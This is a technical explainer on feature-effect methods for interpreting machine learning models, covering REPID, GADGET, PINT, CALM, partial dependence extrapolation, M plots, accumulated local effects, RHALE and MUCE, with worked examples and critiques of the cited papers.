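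Britton's method, VINE, first clusters ICE curves with similar slopes. It then looks for a rule for each cluster, the single threshold on one feature that best separates it from all other cases, and merges clusters with similar rules. Herbinger and colleagues object that the analyst must choose the number of clusters and that separately chosen rules can overlap. In their test, two clusters gave a sensible division, but asking for five produced groups that still mixed curves of different shapes.

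Their own method, REPID, looks for the rules and the groups at the same time. For any group G, it measures how much the ICE curves disagree:

R(G) = Σ_v Σ_i [ICE_i(v) − PD_G(v)]².

The sums run over the grid values v and the cases i in the group. ICE_i is case i's curve minus its mean over the grid, and PD_G is the average of these centred curves within the group. Centring removes differences in height, so R(G) is zero if all the curves are parallel. Herbinger and colleagues prove that R(G) depends only on interactions that involve the feature of interest.

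One split then works as follows:

1. Centre every ICE curve and calculate R for all the cases together.
2. Take one of the other features and a threshold, and divide the cases into those at or below the threshold and those above it.
3. Calculate R for each of the two groups and add the results.
4. Repeat this for every threshold on every other feature, and keep the split with the lowest total.

The four cases in the first table are enough to do this. Their curves for x1 already have a mean of zero over the grid, so they need no further centring. The only other feature is x2, with values −1.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.

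| Split on x2 | Groups | Total R |
|---|---|---|
| None | {−1.5, 0.4, 0.5, 1} | 36.2 |
| Between −1.5 and 0.4 | {−1.5} and {0.4, 0.5, 1} | 2.1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.5 | {−1.5, 0.4} and {0.5, 1} | 19.3 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | {−1.5, 0.4, 0.5} and {1} | 25.4 |

The best split separates the one falling curve from the three rising ones and removes 94% of the disagreement. The average curve is −1.5v in the first region and about 0.63v in the second, compared with 0.1v overall.

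Over the full distribution of the product model, the best first split is at x2 = 0. It gives two lines with slopes of −0.80 and 0.80 and removes 64% of the disagreement. Splitting each half again gives four groups and removes 88% in total. These regional curves show the interaction that the flat average hid, but they approximate it in steps. No finite number of splits removes all the disagreement, because the slope changes continuously with x2.

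They do better when the interaction has thresholds. Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest on 500 simulated cases in which the slope for x2 is 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on whether x3 is zero and whether x1 is positive. REPID split first on x3, which removed 83.5% of the disagreement, and then on x1 in both groups, which brought the total to 97.5%.

In a random forest predicting survival on the Titanic, REPID split the curves for age by sex, class, fare and port of embarkation, but this removed only 64% of the variation among them. In the resulting regional curves, the predicted chance of survival drops steeply between birth and the age of 20 to 30 for men in the middle and lower classes, but stays high at every age for women with expensive tickets or in the better classes.

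REPID builds a separate set of groups for each feature, which makes it hard to compare features. GADGET, which Herbinger and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds up R over several features and looks for one set of groups that suits them all. They tested it on a neural network trained on 500 cases in which the slope for x1 is 3 when x3 is positive and −3 otherwise. The overall curve for x1 is nearly flat. GADGET made a single split, at x3 = −0.003, which removed almost 99% of the disagreement among the curves for x1.

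*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a model class, CALM, that builds the groups into the model. CALM predicts with a sum of one-feature curves, and each feature can have several curves for different regions. The training procedure finds the regions by fitting a black-box model and then splitting its ICE curves much as REPID does. In one test, the effect of x2 was multiplied by a function of x3 and canceled on average, as in the product model. A model with one curve per feature explained 53% of the variance in the outcome. CALM explained 96% by dividing x3 into four ranges, and a model with two-feature surfaces explained 97%.

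### Too many curves, or groups found by chance

Splitting gives up the main attraction of partial dependence, which summarises a feature in one simple curve. Three levels of splits can produce eight curves for a single feature. Herbinger and colleagues accept that deep splitting makes the result harder to interpret. Their methods stop splitting when a group becomes too small, the tree reaches a set depth, or a new split achieves too little compared with the previous one. Analysts can also use the share of disagreement removed to judge whether the extra curves are worth having.

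In the CALM experiments on 24 real data sets, models with at most two levels of splits had on average about eight more curves than a model with one curve per feature. On the regression data sets where a black box was more accurate than the model with one curve per feature, one level of splits closed a median of 17% of the accuracy gap, two levels closed 37% and three levels closed 49%. The number of interactions to inspect roughly doubled with each level.

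In a user study, 25 people answered questions about the effect of the hour on bike rentals. They got 54% right with CALM's regional curves and 34% right with a main curve and heat maps. The study did not balance the order of the two conditions, so practice may have affected the result. It also did not test a single average curve on its own.

A more serious objection is that a split can reduce R by chance. Dividing a group can never increase R, so a search over many features and thresholds will nearly always find a split that lowers it. Suppose the four-case example included a third feature that the model ignores, and its value happened to be low only for the case (−1, −1.5). Splitting on this feature would remove 94% of the disagreement, the same as splitting on x2. A minimum group size makes such accidents less likely but does not rule them out.

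A split can also reflect an interaction that exists in the fitted model but not in the process that generated the data. Herbinger and colleagues propose PINT to screen out features with such false interactions before any splitting. PINT repeatedly shuffles the outcomes among the cases, retrains the model and recalculates R for every feature. GADGET then considers only the features whose R on the real data is larger than, for example, 95% of the values from the shuffled data.

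One test of PINT used an outcome in which only x1 and x2 interact, x3 is a noisy copy of x2, and x4 is irrelevant. Without PINT, GADGET also split on x3, and sometimes on x4. PINT excluded both features every time, at sample sizes of 300 and 500.

Shuffling the outcomes, however, removes every effect, not only the interactions. The artificial data of Friedman and Popescu keep the separate effects of the features and so match the hypothesis of "no interaction" more closely, but they require a good additive model. Herbinger and colleagues describe PINT as a detection procedure, not a formal test, and show that it can raise too many false alarms when features depend strongly on each other and a false interaction is easier to learn than the true effect. PINT also screens features, not individual thresholds, and it requires retraining, which an analyst cannot do if they can only submit rows to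 a finished model.

Another answer is to check whether the same groups reappear in different samples. The CALM experiments refitted the model on five overlapping parts of each data set. For 71% of the 376 features, all five refits produced the same structure of splits. This is weaker evidence of stable groups than it seems, because refits that all leave a feature unsplit count as agreeing, and the method considers splitting only about half of the features in each data set.

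Correlation can also lead the search to split on the wrong feature. Herbinger and colleagues proved in 2022 that correlation between the feature of interest and the others does not affect REPID's splits. The proof takes f as given, but a model trained on correlated data may predict erratically at feature combinations missing from that data, and ICE curves pass through such combinations. In their 2023 experiments with GADGET, Herbinger and colleagues raised the correlation between x1 and x3 to 0.9 and trained neural networks on 30 simulated data sets. GADGET's first split was on the wrong feature in 30% of the runs when it used partial dependence, and in none when it used accumulated local effects.

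## Correlated features, M plots and accumulated local effects

GADGET's wrong splits came from a problem that can affect any ICE or partial dependence curve when features are correlated. The objection runs as follows:

1. ICE and partial dependence combine each grid value with the other features of every case.
2. If the features depend on each other, many of these combinations never occur in the training data.
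3. The data do not constrain a flexible model's predictions for such combinations, so the predictions depend on how the learning algorithm happens to extrapolate.
4. The curves can therefore have shapes that come from the algorithm and match no relationship in the data.

Such combinations are common in the two test models, where the correlation is 0.8. When x1 = 2, x2 has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so it lies between 0.4 and 2.8 about 95% of the time. Only 34% of all cases have an x2 in that range, so about two thirds of the predictions that partial dependence averages at v = 2 are for unlikely pairs. At v = 0, the share is 23%. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives a starker example. If a model includes both gender and pregnancy status, varying pregnancy status regardless of gender means testing pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

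The third premise applies only to flexible models. Hooker and Mentch prove that in a linear model fitted by least squares, every ICE and partial dependence curve is a straight line whose slope is the fitted coefficient, regardless of correlation. They argue that the curves are misleading when the features are correlated and the model is flexible, which is very common in practice.

Hooker and Mentch's simulation with random forests shows how an irrelevant feature can seem to matter. The outcome was x1 plus a little noise, so x2 had no effect on it, but the two features were strongly correlated. They trained a forest on 200 cases and repeated this 100 times. The forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x1 where there were data, but also depended on x2 in the empty corners of the feature space.

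No training case has a high x1 and a low x2, so the region of a tree that covers this corner of the feature space must extend to data elsewhere. In some trees it includes cases where both features are high, and the prediction is high, while in others it includes cases where both are low, and the prediction is low. The forest averages these trees, so its prediction in the corner is too low. For a case with a high x1, the ICE curve for x2 therefore rises, although x2 has no influence on the outcome.

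Neural networks trained on the same kind of data instead made predictions that varied widely from one network to the next in the empty corners, so the curve from any single network was unreliable there. The same altered cases cause errors in permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures how much accuracy the model loses. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) reruns a test case by Hooker and colleagues and finds that the estimates match the true values when the features are uncorrelated, but that unrestricted shuffling gives wrong values for the two features that can be correlated.

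Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each ICE curve with a dot at the case's actual feature value. They demonstrate this on 1,000 simulated cases where the outcome is 10·x1², plus 1 if x2 is at least zero, plus noise. No case has positive values of both features. In a random forest's ICE plot for x1, the curves for cases with a positive x2 have dots only to the left of zero. To the right, the curves still rise roughly in proportion to x1². This extrapolation happens to match the formula used to generate the data, but another algorithm might extrapolate differently, and one could not tell from the data which was right.

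Goldstein and colleagues call every point on a curve except its dot an extrapolation. This is too strict, because another case may have almost the same values as the altered one. A long stretch without dots across a whole group of similar curves is a better sign of extrapolation. In their random forest predicting diabetes among 332 Pima Indians, the highest curves for skin thickness belong mainly to younger people, and the predicted effect of thick skin folds for this group is an extrapolation.

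### Whether extrapolated predictions matter

One defense of ICE curves is that an extrapolated prediction is still a fact about the model. Goldstein and colleagues distinguish between studying a fitted model because it will make future predictions and studying the process that generated the data. For the first purpose, the shape of f matters even if it corresponds to nothing in the world.

This reply is sufficient if the model may actually receive the altered cases. A bank might want to know how its loan model would treat an unusual applicant, and an engineer might look for inputs that produce absurd outputs. The reply also applies when the population changes. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, advises analysts to ask which feature distribution the model will be used on, and for which distribution its predictions are valid. If the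 model will be used on a broader distribution than the one where its predictions are valid, extrapolated predictions will affect real decisions, and a curve that includes them can reveal the problem.

The reply fails if readers take a partial dependence curve as a summary of what the model learned from its data. Grömping trained two random forests on 2,000 simulated cases with a correlation of −0.9 between the two features. At each split, one forest could use either feature, while the other could use only one picked at random. Each forest explained 95.3% of the variance in the training data, but their curves differed. Over a grid covering the whole feature space, their mean squared errors were 133 and 336, compared with 0.04 for a linear model of the correct form.

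Real data rarely allow such a check. *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2023) predicts claim frequencies from 678,007 French motor insurance records. One feature is the bonus-malus level, which is lower for drivers with a good claims history. No driver under 25 has the lowest level, so claims data cannot show whether a prediction for a driver of that age and level is right.

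### M plots

One remedy is to draw each ICE curve only where there are data. Hooker and Mentch use a solid line for values that are plausible given the case's other features and a broken line elsewhere. In their simulation they knew the conditional distribution that determines which values are plausible, but in practice an analyst has to estimate it.

Averaging only the solid parts seems like the natural next step. But each case would then contribute to the average only near its own value of the feature, so the average at v = 2 would cover different cases from the average at v = 0. Hooker and Mentch warn that this could attribute the effect of x2 to x1. The average would approach the M plot, which is

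M(v) = E[f(v, C) | X = v],

where X is the feature of interest and C stands for the other features. The condition X = v is the only difference from partial dependence.

In the unused-feature model, f = x1, the M plot for x2 is

M(v) = E[x1 | x2 = v] = 0.8v.

The M plot for x2 has a slope of 0.8 even though the model ignores x2, because cases with a high x2 also tend to have a high x1. If f has no interaction between X and the other features C, so that f(X, C) = g(X) + h(C), then M(v) = g(v) + E[h(C) | X = v]. The second term adds the effects of any features correlated with X. Apley compares this to omitted-variable bias in regression, where leaving out a relevant variable distorts the coefficient of a correlated one.

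In 2020, Grömping knew of no scientific recommendation for M plots. Three years later, Richman and Wüthrich proposed the same curve as a "marginal conditional expectation plot". They estimate it with a second neural network, trained to predict the original model's output while a random subset of the features, half of them on average, is hidden. This network can then estimate the average prediction given any subset of the features.

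In the insurance data, the new plot and partial dependence are similar for the bonus-malus level but differ for age among young drivers. Richman and Wüthrich count it in the new plot's favour that it is close to the observed claim frequency at each age, but this does not show that the curve isolates the effect of age. If f estimates the average outcome well, then M(v) is close to E[Y | X = v], the average outcome at X = v, whether or not f uses that feature. The M plot for x2 in the unused-feature model would also match the observed averages. Since young drivers can't have the lowest bonus-malus level, their part of the age curve also includes the effect of their higher levels.

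The M plot is still the right curve for guessing a prediction from a driver's age alone, and it does not extrapolate.

### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) use the same conditional distribution as the M plot but average changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. For a smooth f, the definition is

ALE(v) = ∫ E[∂f(z, C)/∂z | X = z] dz − constant,

where the integral runs from a point near the lowest value of the feature up to v. The derivative ∂f/∂z is the slope of a case's ICE curve at z. The expectation averages this slope among cases whose real value is z, and the integral adds up the average slopes. The constant makes the curve average zero over all cases, so only its rises and falls have a meaning, not its height.

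Because tree-based models have no useful slopes, Apley estimates the curve from differences between predictions:

1. Divide the range of the feature into K intervals, usually with the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case, predict twice, with the feature set to the upper and then the lower end of the case's interval and everything else unchanged. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
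3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract the mean of the resulting curve over all cases.

The table applies the first three steps to x1 in the model f = x1 + x2², with six cases and the intervals 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3.

| Case (x1, x2) | Interval for x1 | Prediction at lower end | Prediction at upper end | Difference | Interval average |
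|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 1) | 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.2, 1) | 1 to 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.6, 2) | 1 to 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| (2.3, 2) | 2 to 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| (2.9, 3) | 2 to 3 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the averages gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the interval ends. Apley calculates the mean by giving each case the curve's value at the upper end of its interval, so the mean here is 2. Subtracting this gives a centred curve of −2, −1, 0 and 1, a straight line with slope 1. This is the correct effect of x1, even though x2 rises with x1.

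An M plot of the same cases wrongly includes the effect of x2 in the effect of x1. The average prediction rises by 7.95, from 1.15 in the first interval to 9.1 in the last. The average x1 rises by only 1.95 between these intervals, and the remaining 6 comes from x2².

ALE avoids this error because both predictions in a pair use the same other features. If f = g + h, the difference for a case with other features c is

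[g(upper) + h(c)] − [g(lower) + h(c)] = g(upper) − g(lower).

The term h(c) cancels within each case, before any averaging. Correlation still determines which cases fall into an interval, but in an additive model it no longer affects the result. In the unused-feature model, every difference for x2 is zero, so the ALE curve is correctly flat. The method also extrapolates very little if the intervals are narrow, because it evaluates each case only at the ends of that case's interval.

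### Evidence from simulations and the cost

Apley tested the method on data from the same formula. In the first example, 200 cases lie close to the line x2 = x1, and the outcome is exactly x1 + x2². The model is a regression tree with 100 leaves, roughly the best size according to cross-validation. The ALE curves are close to the true line for x1 and the true parabola for x2. The M plots for the two features are close to each other, and each mixes the effects of both features.

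Partial dependence fails because its averages include predictions from the empty corners. For a low x1, it includes pairs with a high x2, where the tree's predictions are much too high, so the curve for x1 is too high on the left. In the opposite corner the tree's predictions are too low, so the curve for x2 is too low on the left.

The second example adds noise to the outcome and replaces the tree with a small neural network. Apley generated 50 data sets of 200 cases and trained a network on each. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. This problem could not be detected from the networks' accuracy. In cross-validation they explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance, and a perfect model would have explained 97.2% because of the noise.

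Both examples favour ALE because the true process has no interaction and the correlation is very strong. On real data, partial dependence and ALE can give similar results. Apley also fitted boosted trees to census records of 30,162 people to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and the two plots were nearly identical. Grömping found fairly similar curves for a random forest that predicts the fuel economy of 392 cars, although engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90.

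ALE also requires much less computation than partial dependence. It takes 2n predictions for n cases, regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence takes Kn on a grid of K values. For the 20,640 census districts, ALE takes 41,280 predictions per feature, compared with about 2.1 million for partial dependence on a 101-point grid. With the income model, Apley computed an ALE curve with 500 intervals in about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve with 100 grid values in about 9 minutes.

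Grömping points out that ALE, which takes less computation than partial dependence, can also approximate it. Shuffling the feature of interest among the cases removes its correlation with the other features, and the ALE curve then estimates partial dependence. The shuffled cases include unrealistic ones, so this shortcut brings back the extrapolation.

For two features, ALE divides the plane into rectangular cells and takes a difference of differences for each case:

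[f(u₂, v₂, c) − f(u₁, v₂, c)] − [f(u₂, v₁, c) − f(u₁, v₁, c)],

where u₁ and u₂ are the ends of the cell for one feature, and v₁ and v₂ are the ends for the other. This takes 4n predictions, compared with K²n for partial dependence.

The resulting surface is easy to misread because it excludes the separate effects of both features. In the income model, the surface for age and weekly working hours falls by 0.5 on the log-odds scale when a 75-year-old goes from 35 to 80 hours. The predicted chance of a high income still increases, because the log-odds rise by about 0.6 once the separate curve for hours is added.

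### Three curves for the product model

The methods' results differ most when features both interact and correlate, as in the product model f = x1·x2. The curve for x1 follows from each method's definition.

Partial dependence is flat at zero, as the previous section showed.

The M plot averages v·x2 over cases with x1 = v. The mean of x2 in these cases is 0.8v, so the average is 0.8v². Because E[x1²] = 1, the mean of this curve over all cases is 0.8, and the centred curve is 0.8(v² − 1).

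The slope of a case's ICE curve is its value of x2, and the average slope among cases with x1 = z is 0.8z. ALE integrates this average up to v, which gives 0.4v² plus a constant, and centring gives 0.4(v² − 1).

| Centred curve | Unused-feature model, x1 | Unused-feature model, x2 | Product model, x1 or x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | v | 0 | 0 |
| M plot | v | 0.8v | 0.8(v² − 1) |
| ALE | v | 0 | 0.4(v² − 1) |

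Apley also discusses the product model, but his preprint gives the ALE curve as ρ(x1² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.8, this is twice the curve derived above and the same as the centred M plot. The preprint's formula lacks the factor of one half that comes from integrating z. Grömping derives the ALE curve for any linear model with two normally distributed features and an interaction. This formula includes the factor and gives 0.4v² plus a constant for the product model.

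Partial dependence averages the effect of x1 over all cases, so opposite effects cancel. The slope of the ALE curve at a given value of x1 averages the effect over only the cases with that value. A small increase in x1 raises the prediction at an average rate of 0.8 among cases with x1 = 1 and lowers it at the same rate among cases with x1 = −1. The M plot shows that predictions tend to be high when x1 is far from zero in either direction.

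The ALE curve is harder to interpret over larger distances. It rises by 1.6 between v = 0 and v = 2. But changing x1 to 2 for the cases with x1 = 0 leaves their average prediction unchanged, because their mean x2 is zero. Changing x1 to 0 for the cases with x1 = 2 lowers their average prediction by 3.2. The curve's rise matches neither result because each short segment comes from different cases, and the sum of the segments need not be the effect of the whole change for any case.

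When features interact, the ALE curve includes half of the M plot's quadratic term. Grömping considers this a serious defect, because the M plot's main fault is that it includes the influence of correlated features. Grömping concludes that ALE is conceptually flawed whenever correlation and interaction both matter, and that partial dependence is the only convincing one of the three methods. ALE also recovers the shape of a product g·h only if the two factors involve independent features, a condition that partial dependence does not need.

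Apley had anticipated the objection, arguing that a parabola may be more informative than a flat line. With a strong positive correlation, the local effect of x1 is typically positive when x1 is above zero and negative when it is below, as in a quadratic relationship. He also doubts that separate effects mean much when there is a strong interaction, and calls the debate "largely academic" because an analyst should also look at the interaction.

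Hooker and Mentch describe another approach, which finds the sum of a function of x1 and a function of the other features that best approximates f over the real feature distribution. For the product model, the best function of x1 is about 0.49(v² − 1). Four reasonable definitions give four different curves, and none of them shows that the effect of x1 depends on the sign of x2. An analyst needs ICE curves or a two-feature plot to see that. It is misleading to call any one of these averages "the" effect of x1.

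Grömping's preference for partial dependence also assumes that f extrapolates well. In the same simulations with a correlation of −0.9, the ICE curves of the less accurate forest rose slightly near each case's real value and fell elsewhere. At any v, most cases had real values far from v, so partial dependence was almost flat. The ALE curve used only the parts near real values, and in the middle of the range its slope roughly matched that of the process behind the data. Neither curve was accurate towards the edges.

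For correlated features, Grömping recommends a stratified partial dependence plot. Like the regional effect methods, it has a separate curve for each group of cases, but the analyst groups the cases by the correlated feature and draws each curve only over the range of the plotted feature that occurs in its group. Splitting the cases of the product model into quarters by x2 gives four lines for x1, with slopes of about −1.27, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.27. The falling lines lie mostly to the left of zero and the rising lines mostly to the right, so the plot shows both the interaction and the correlation. In the forest for fuel economy, the plot shows that predicted miles per gallon fall steeply with engine displacement among the cars with the least horsepower but hardly at all among those with the most.

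### Intervals and differences between cases

The ALE estimate also depends on the number of intervals. With a single interval, the method moves every case from the feature's lowest value to its highest, and the average difference equals the change in partial dependence between those two points. For x1 in the product model, this gives a flat estimate. With two intervals that meet at zero, the estimate is V-shaped, with slopes of −0.64 and 0.64. It approaches the parabola only as the intervals narrow. Wide intervals therefore bring back the extrapolation that ALE is meant to avoid, but narrow intervals contain few cases, so their averages are noisy.

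*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) shows both problems with 60 simulated cases. Five equal intervals gave a biased curve, and 50 gave a very noisy one. The RHALE method calculates the slope of f at each case, then chooses intervals of different widths to minimize the variation in slope within them. Each interval must hold a minimum number of cases, and the method slightly favors intervals that hold many. In the example, it used six intervals where the effect changed and one wide interval where the effect was constant.

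Gkolemis and colleagues also tested the method on a neural network that predicts house values in California. They treated the curve from all 15,639 training cases as the truth and re-estimated it from random samples of 1,000. The automatic intervals did about as well as the best equal-width intervals, which an analyst would not know in advance. But the method has three settings, and they acknowledge that the defaults may need adjusting for very small data sets.

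ALE also requires the feature's values to have an order, because it adds up differences from left to right. For an unordered categorical feature, such as a car's region of origin, the analyst has to invent one, which Grömping lists as a limitation of ALE.

A single ALE curve, like a partial dependence curve, can hide opposite effects. Gkolemis and colleagues reuse Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, in which the effects of X2 cancel out and the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve. RHALE adds the standard deviation of the slopes to the plot and shows their distribution within each interval, which reveals the two opposite groups of slopes.

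The spread is also informative in the product model. Among cases with x1 = v, the slopes for x1 have a mean of 0.8v and a standard deviation of 0.6. At v = 2, fewer than 1% of the slopes are negative, so the rising ALE curve describes nearly every case. At v = 0.5, about a quarter are negative. The spread does not show which other feature causes it, and Gkolemis and colleagues note that it measures the amount of variation but not its type.

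RHALE can also miss an effect completely, because it measures the slope only at the cases. In the simulation with cancelling effects, the slopes for X3 are all zero, so Gkolemis and colleagues conclude that X3 is unrelated to the output. But the output jumps by 10·X2 at X3 = 0, and RHALE misses this jump because it lies between cases. A tree-based model's predictions change only in jumps, so its slopes would be zero for every feature. The paired differences in the original estimator do span the jump. They still average close to zero in this simulation, but they range from about −10 to 10 for individual cases.

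## Varying several features at once with MUCE

In the product model, f = x1·x2, raising both features of the case (1, 0.5) together increases the prediction by more than the sum of the separate increases shown by its two ICE curves. Multivariate Conditional Expectation (MUCE) searches for such joint changes. At each value of the feature of interest near a case, it looks for small changes in the other features that make the prediction as high or as low as possible. This gives two curves, which should lie above and below the ICE curve.

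Despite its name, MUCE reports extremes rather than an expectation. These extremes do not depend on how common a combination of feature values is in the data.

### A stored grid for single cases

Ruiz-España and colleagues base MUCE on their own version of ICE, which replaces the training data with a stored grid of values between each feature's lowest and highest. One advantage for privacy is that a hospital could share a model and its grid without sharing patients' records, because the grid does not show which values belonged to the same patient. However, the lowest and highest values come from real people, and a highest age of 104, for example, could identify someone.

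Ruiz-España and colleagues also describe the grid as less sensitive to unpopulated regions, because it can include values that never occur in the data. This fills gaps in the curve but doesn't make the predictions there more reliable.

### The stability range and the search

To keep the explanation local, the method defines a stability range around the case's value of each feature:

S_i = [x_i − δ_i, x_i + δ_i],

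where x_i is the case's value of feature i. In all the experiments, δ_i is 5% of the distance between the lowest and highest values of a numerical feature, so the whole range covers a tenth of that distance. If the feature is a sensor reading, δ_i could instead be the sensor's known measurement error. The indices would then describe how much the prediction could change because of measurement error, which is probably their most useful interpretation. Ruiz-España and colleagues warn that a very narrow range can hide large changes in the prediction and that a very wide one makes changes more likely.

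MUCE uses hill climbing, a search that repeatedly takes the best available small step. The search for the highest prediction works as follows:

1. Start at the case, with the feature of interest at its real value.
2. Create candidates by raising or lowering one of the other features by one step. Each candidate changes only one feature.
3. Move to the candidate with the highest prediction if it improves on the best so far. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically up to five times, and stop early if no candidate is better.
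4. Record the best prediction and the feature values that produced it.
5. Move the feature of interest by one step, leave the other features where the search left them, and return to step 2. From now on, steps 2 and 3 typically run only once per position.

MUCE searches for the highest prediction twice, once with the feature of interest increasing and once with it decreasing. It searches twice more for the lowest prediction. The recorded values form the maximum and minimum curves.

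The search needs few predictions. With seven features, each repetition tests 12 candidates, two for each of the six other features. If each run has five positions, it needs at most nine repetitions, so the four runs take at most 432 predictions. Testing every combination of 11 values for seven features would take 19.5 million predictions.

The pseudocode by Ruiz-España and colleagues leaves some details unclear. It sets the step size to δ/N, where N is the total number of iterations, but takes only N/2 steps in each direction. With δ = 0.3 and N = 10, each step is 0.03, and the last recorded position is 0.12 from the case, which is less than halfway to the edge of the stability range.

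The pseudocode also doesn't recalculate the best prediction after the feature of interest moves. In a program that followed it literally, the recorded maximum could never fall during a run, even if every prediction at the new position were lower. At least one of the published maximum curves does fall, so the software used for the experiments presumably differs from the pseudocode.

### Integers, categories and yes-or-no features

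For integers and ordered categories, such as income groups, the method rounds the ends of the stability range and uses a step of at least 1. A binary feature has only two values, so the method always tests both and draws bars instead of curves.

Unordered categories have no natural neighbours, so the analyst has to define which ones are close to the case. For a feature that records cities, closeness could mean geographical distance. Ruiz-España and colleagues propose a default that ranks each category by the average distance between the case and its k nearest neighbours in that category, measured on all the other features. The method then uses the closest categories, at least three including the case's own.

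This ranking measures distances to stored cases, which removes part of the grid's privacy advantage. Ruiz-España and colleagues acknowledge the risk of re-identification and suggest using another ranking where that risk matters.

### Stability and uncertainty

Two indices summarise the curves. Stability uses only the ICE curve within the stability range:

stability = 1 − [highest ICE value − lowest ICE value].

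If the predictions are probabilities, stability lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the prediction stays the same across the range when only the feature of interest changes.

Uncertainty uses the gap between the two MUCE curves. Let D_i be the maximum curve minus the minimum curve at position i, where i = 0 is the case's real value and negative positions are below it. The published formulas are

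uncertainty = (D_−N/2 + … + D_0 + … + D_N/2) / N,

uncertainty+ = (D_0 + … + D_N/2) / (N/2),

uncertainty− = (D_−N/2 + … + D_0) / (N/2).

The last two indices show whether the gap is wider when the feature of interest increases or when it decreases.

"Uncertainty" here means the spread of a fixed model's outputs near one case. It is not a calibrated probability of error, so it need not match how often the model is wrong. A model that returns 0.99 for every case has an uncertainty of 0 everywhere, even if half of its predictions are wrong. A perfect classifier changes its output at the true boundary between the classes, so its predictions near that boundary get a high uncertainty even though they are correct.

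The two test models show what the indices measure. Suppose both features range from −3 to 3 in the data, so δ = 0.3. For the case (1, 0.5), x1 can vary from 0.7 to 1.3 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.8. The table assumes that the search finds the true extremes over these ranges and that the averages of the gap are exact. The predictions are not probabilities, but this does not affect the comparison.

| Model and feature of interest | Stability | Uncertainty | Uncertainty− | Uncertainty+ |
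|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused-feature model, x1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unused-feature model, x2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product model, x1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Product model, x2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

In the unused-feature model, f = x1, the unused feature x2 has an uncertainty of 0.60, while x1, the only feature that matters, has an uncertainty of 0. This follows from the definition, because the search for x2's uncertainty can change x1, which changes the prediction, while the search for x1's uncertainty can change only x2, which has no effect.

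A gap between the maximum and minimum curves that changes with v is a sign of an interaction, as is a clear difference between uncertainty+ and uncertainty−. A wide gap is not evidence of an interaction, and neither is a high value of uncertainty+ or uncertainty− alone. Without an interaction, f = g + h, so the maximum curve is g(v) plus the highest value of h, the minimum curve is g(v) plus the lowest, and the gap between them is the same at every v. In the product model, the gap for x1 is 0.8v − 0.2v = 0.6v, which grows with v because the features interact.

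The gap also tends to widen as the number of features grows. Suppose a model has no interactions and each feature can move the prediction by at most 0.01 in either direction. With seven features, six can vary and the gap is 0.12. With 38 features, 37 can vary and the gap is 0.74. If those 37 changes were independent random errors spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, the standard deviation of the prediction would be only about 0.035. The gap is much wider because it comes from combinations in which every error pushes the prediction in the same direction.

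### Tests on a cross, an ellipsoid and California housing

Ruiz-España and colleagues tested the method on classifiers built with XGBoost, a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They trained each model on 70% of the data and measured its AUC on the rest. The AUC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher predicted probability than a random negative one.

The two-dimensional data set has 400 cases, and the 132 positive ones lie inside a cross. The model's AUC was 100%. The results table lists these data as "linearly separable", but no straight line can separate a cross from its surroundings. The three-dimensional data set also has 400 cases. Its negative cases lie inside an ellipsoid with radii of 3, 1 and 1, and the positive ones lie outside. The AUC was 99.87%.

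The real data describe 20,640 census block groups in California. Ruiz-España and colleagues removed every block group with a value below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of any feature, which left 9,490, fewer than half. The filter removed the extreme cases, where a model is most likely to behave strangely. The researchers leave to future work how the method behaves where data are sparse.

To test different kinds of features, they also turned population into a binary feature, median income into five ordered groups, and latitude and longitude into four quadrants. These changes discarded information, and the AUC fell from 96.77% to 87.55%.

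The table shows the published indices for three of the cases. TP3 comes from the cross, TP4 from the ellipsoid, and the last case from the transformed housing data.

| Case and feature of interest | Stability | Uncertainty | Uncertainty− | Uncertainty+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP3, F1 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| TP3, F2 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| TP4, F1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| TP4, F2 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
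| TP4, F3 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Housing, income group | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Housing, quadrant | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Housing, each of the other five | 0.98–1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86–0.87 |

Stability alone can be informative. TP0, another case from the cross, has a stability of 1.00 for F1 and 0.06 for F2. The model classifies it correctly, but a small increase in F2 moves it into an area with few training cases, where the model predicts the wrong class. The low stability for F2 therefore revealed a nearby error in a model with a perfect AUC.

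TP3, with F1 = 1.16 and F2 = −0.14, is the best evidence for MUCE. Within the stability range, varying F1 alone has almost no effect on the prediction, and varying F2 alone changes it by at most 0.16, too little to change the predicted class. But MUCE found that raising F1 by 0.22 while lowering F2 by 0.19 sharply reduces the predicted probability. An analyst with only the two ICE curves would miss this and conclude that the prediction is safe.

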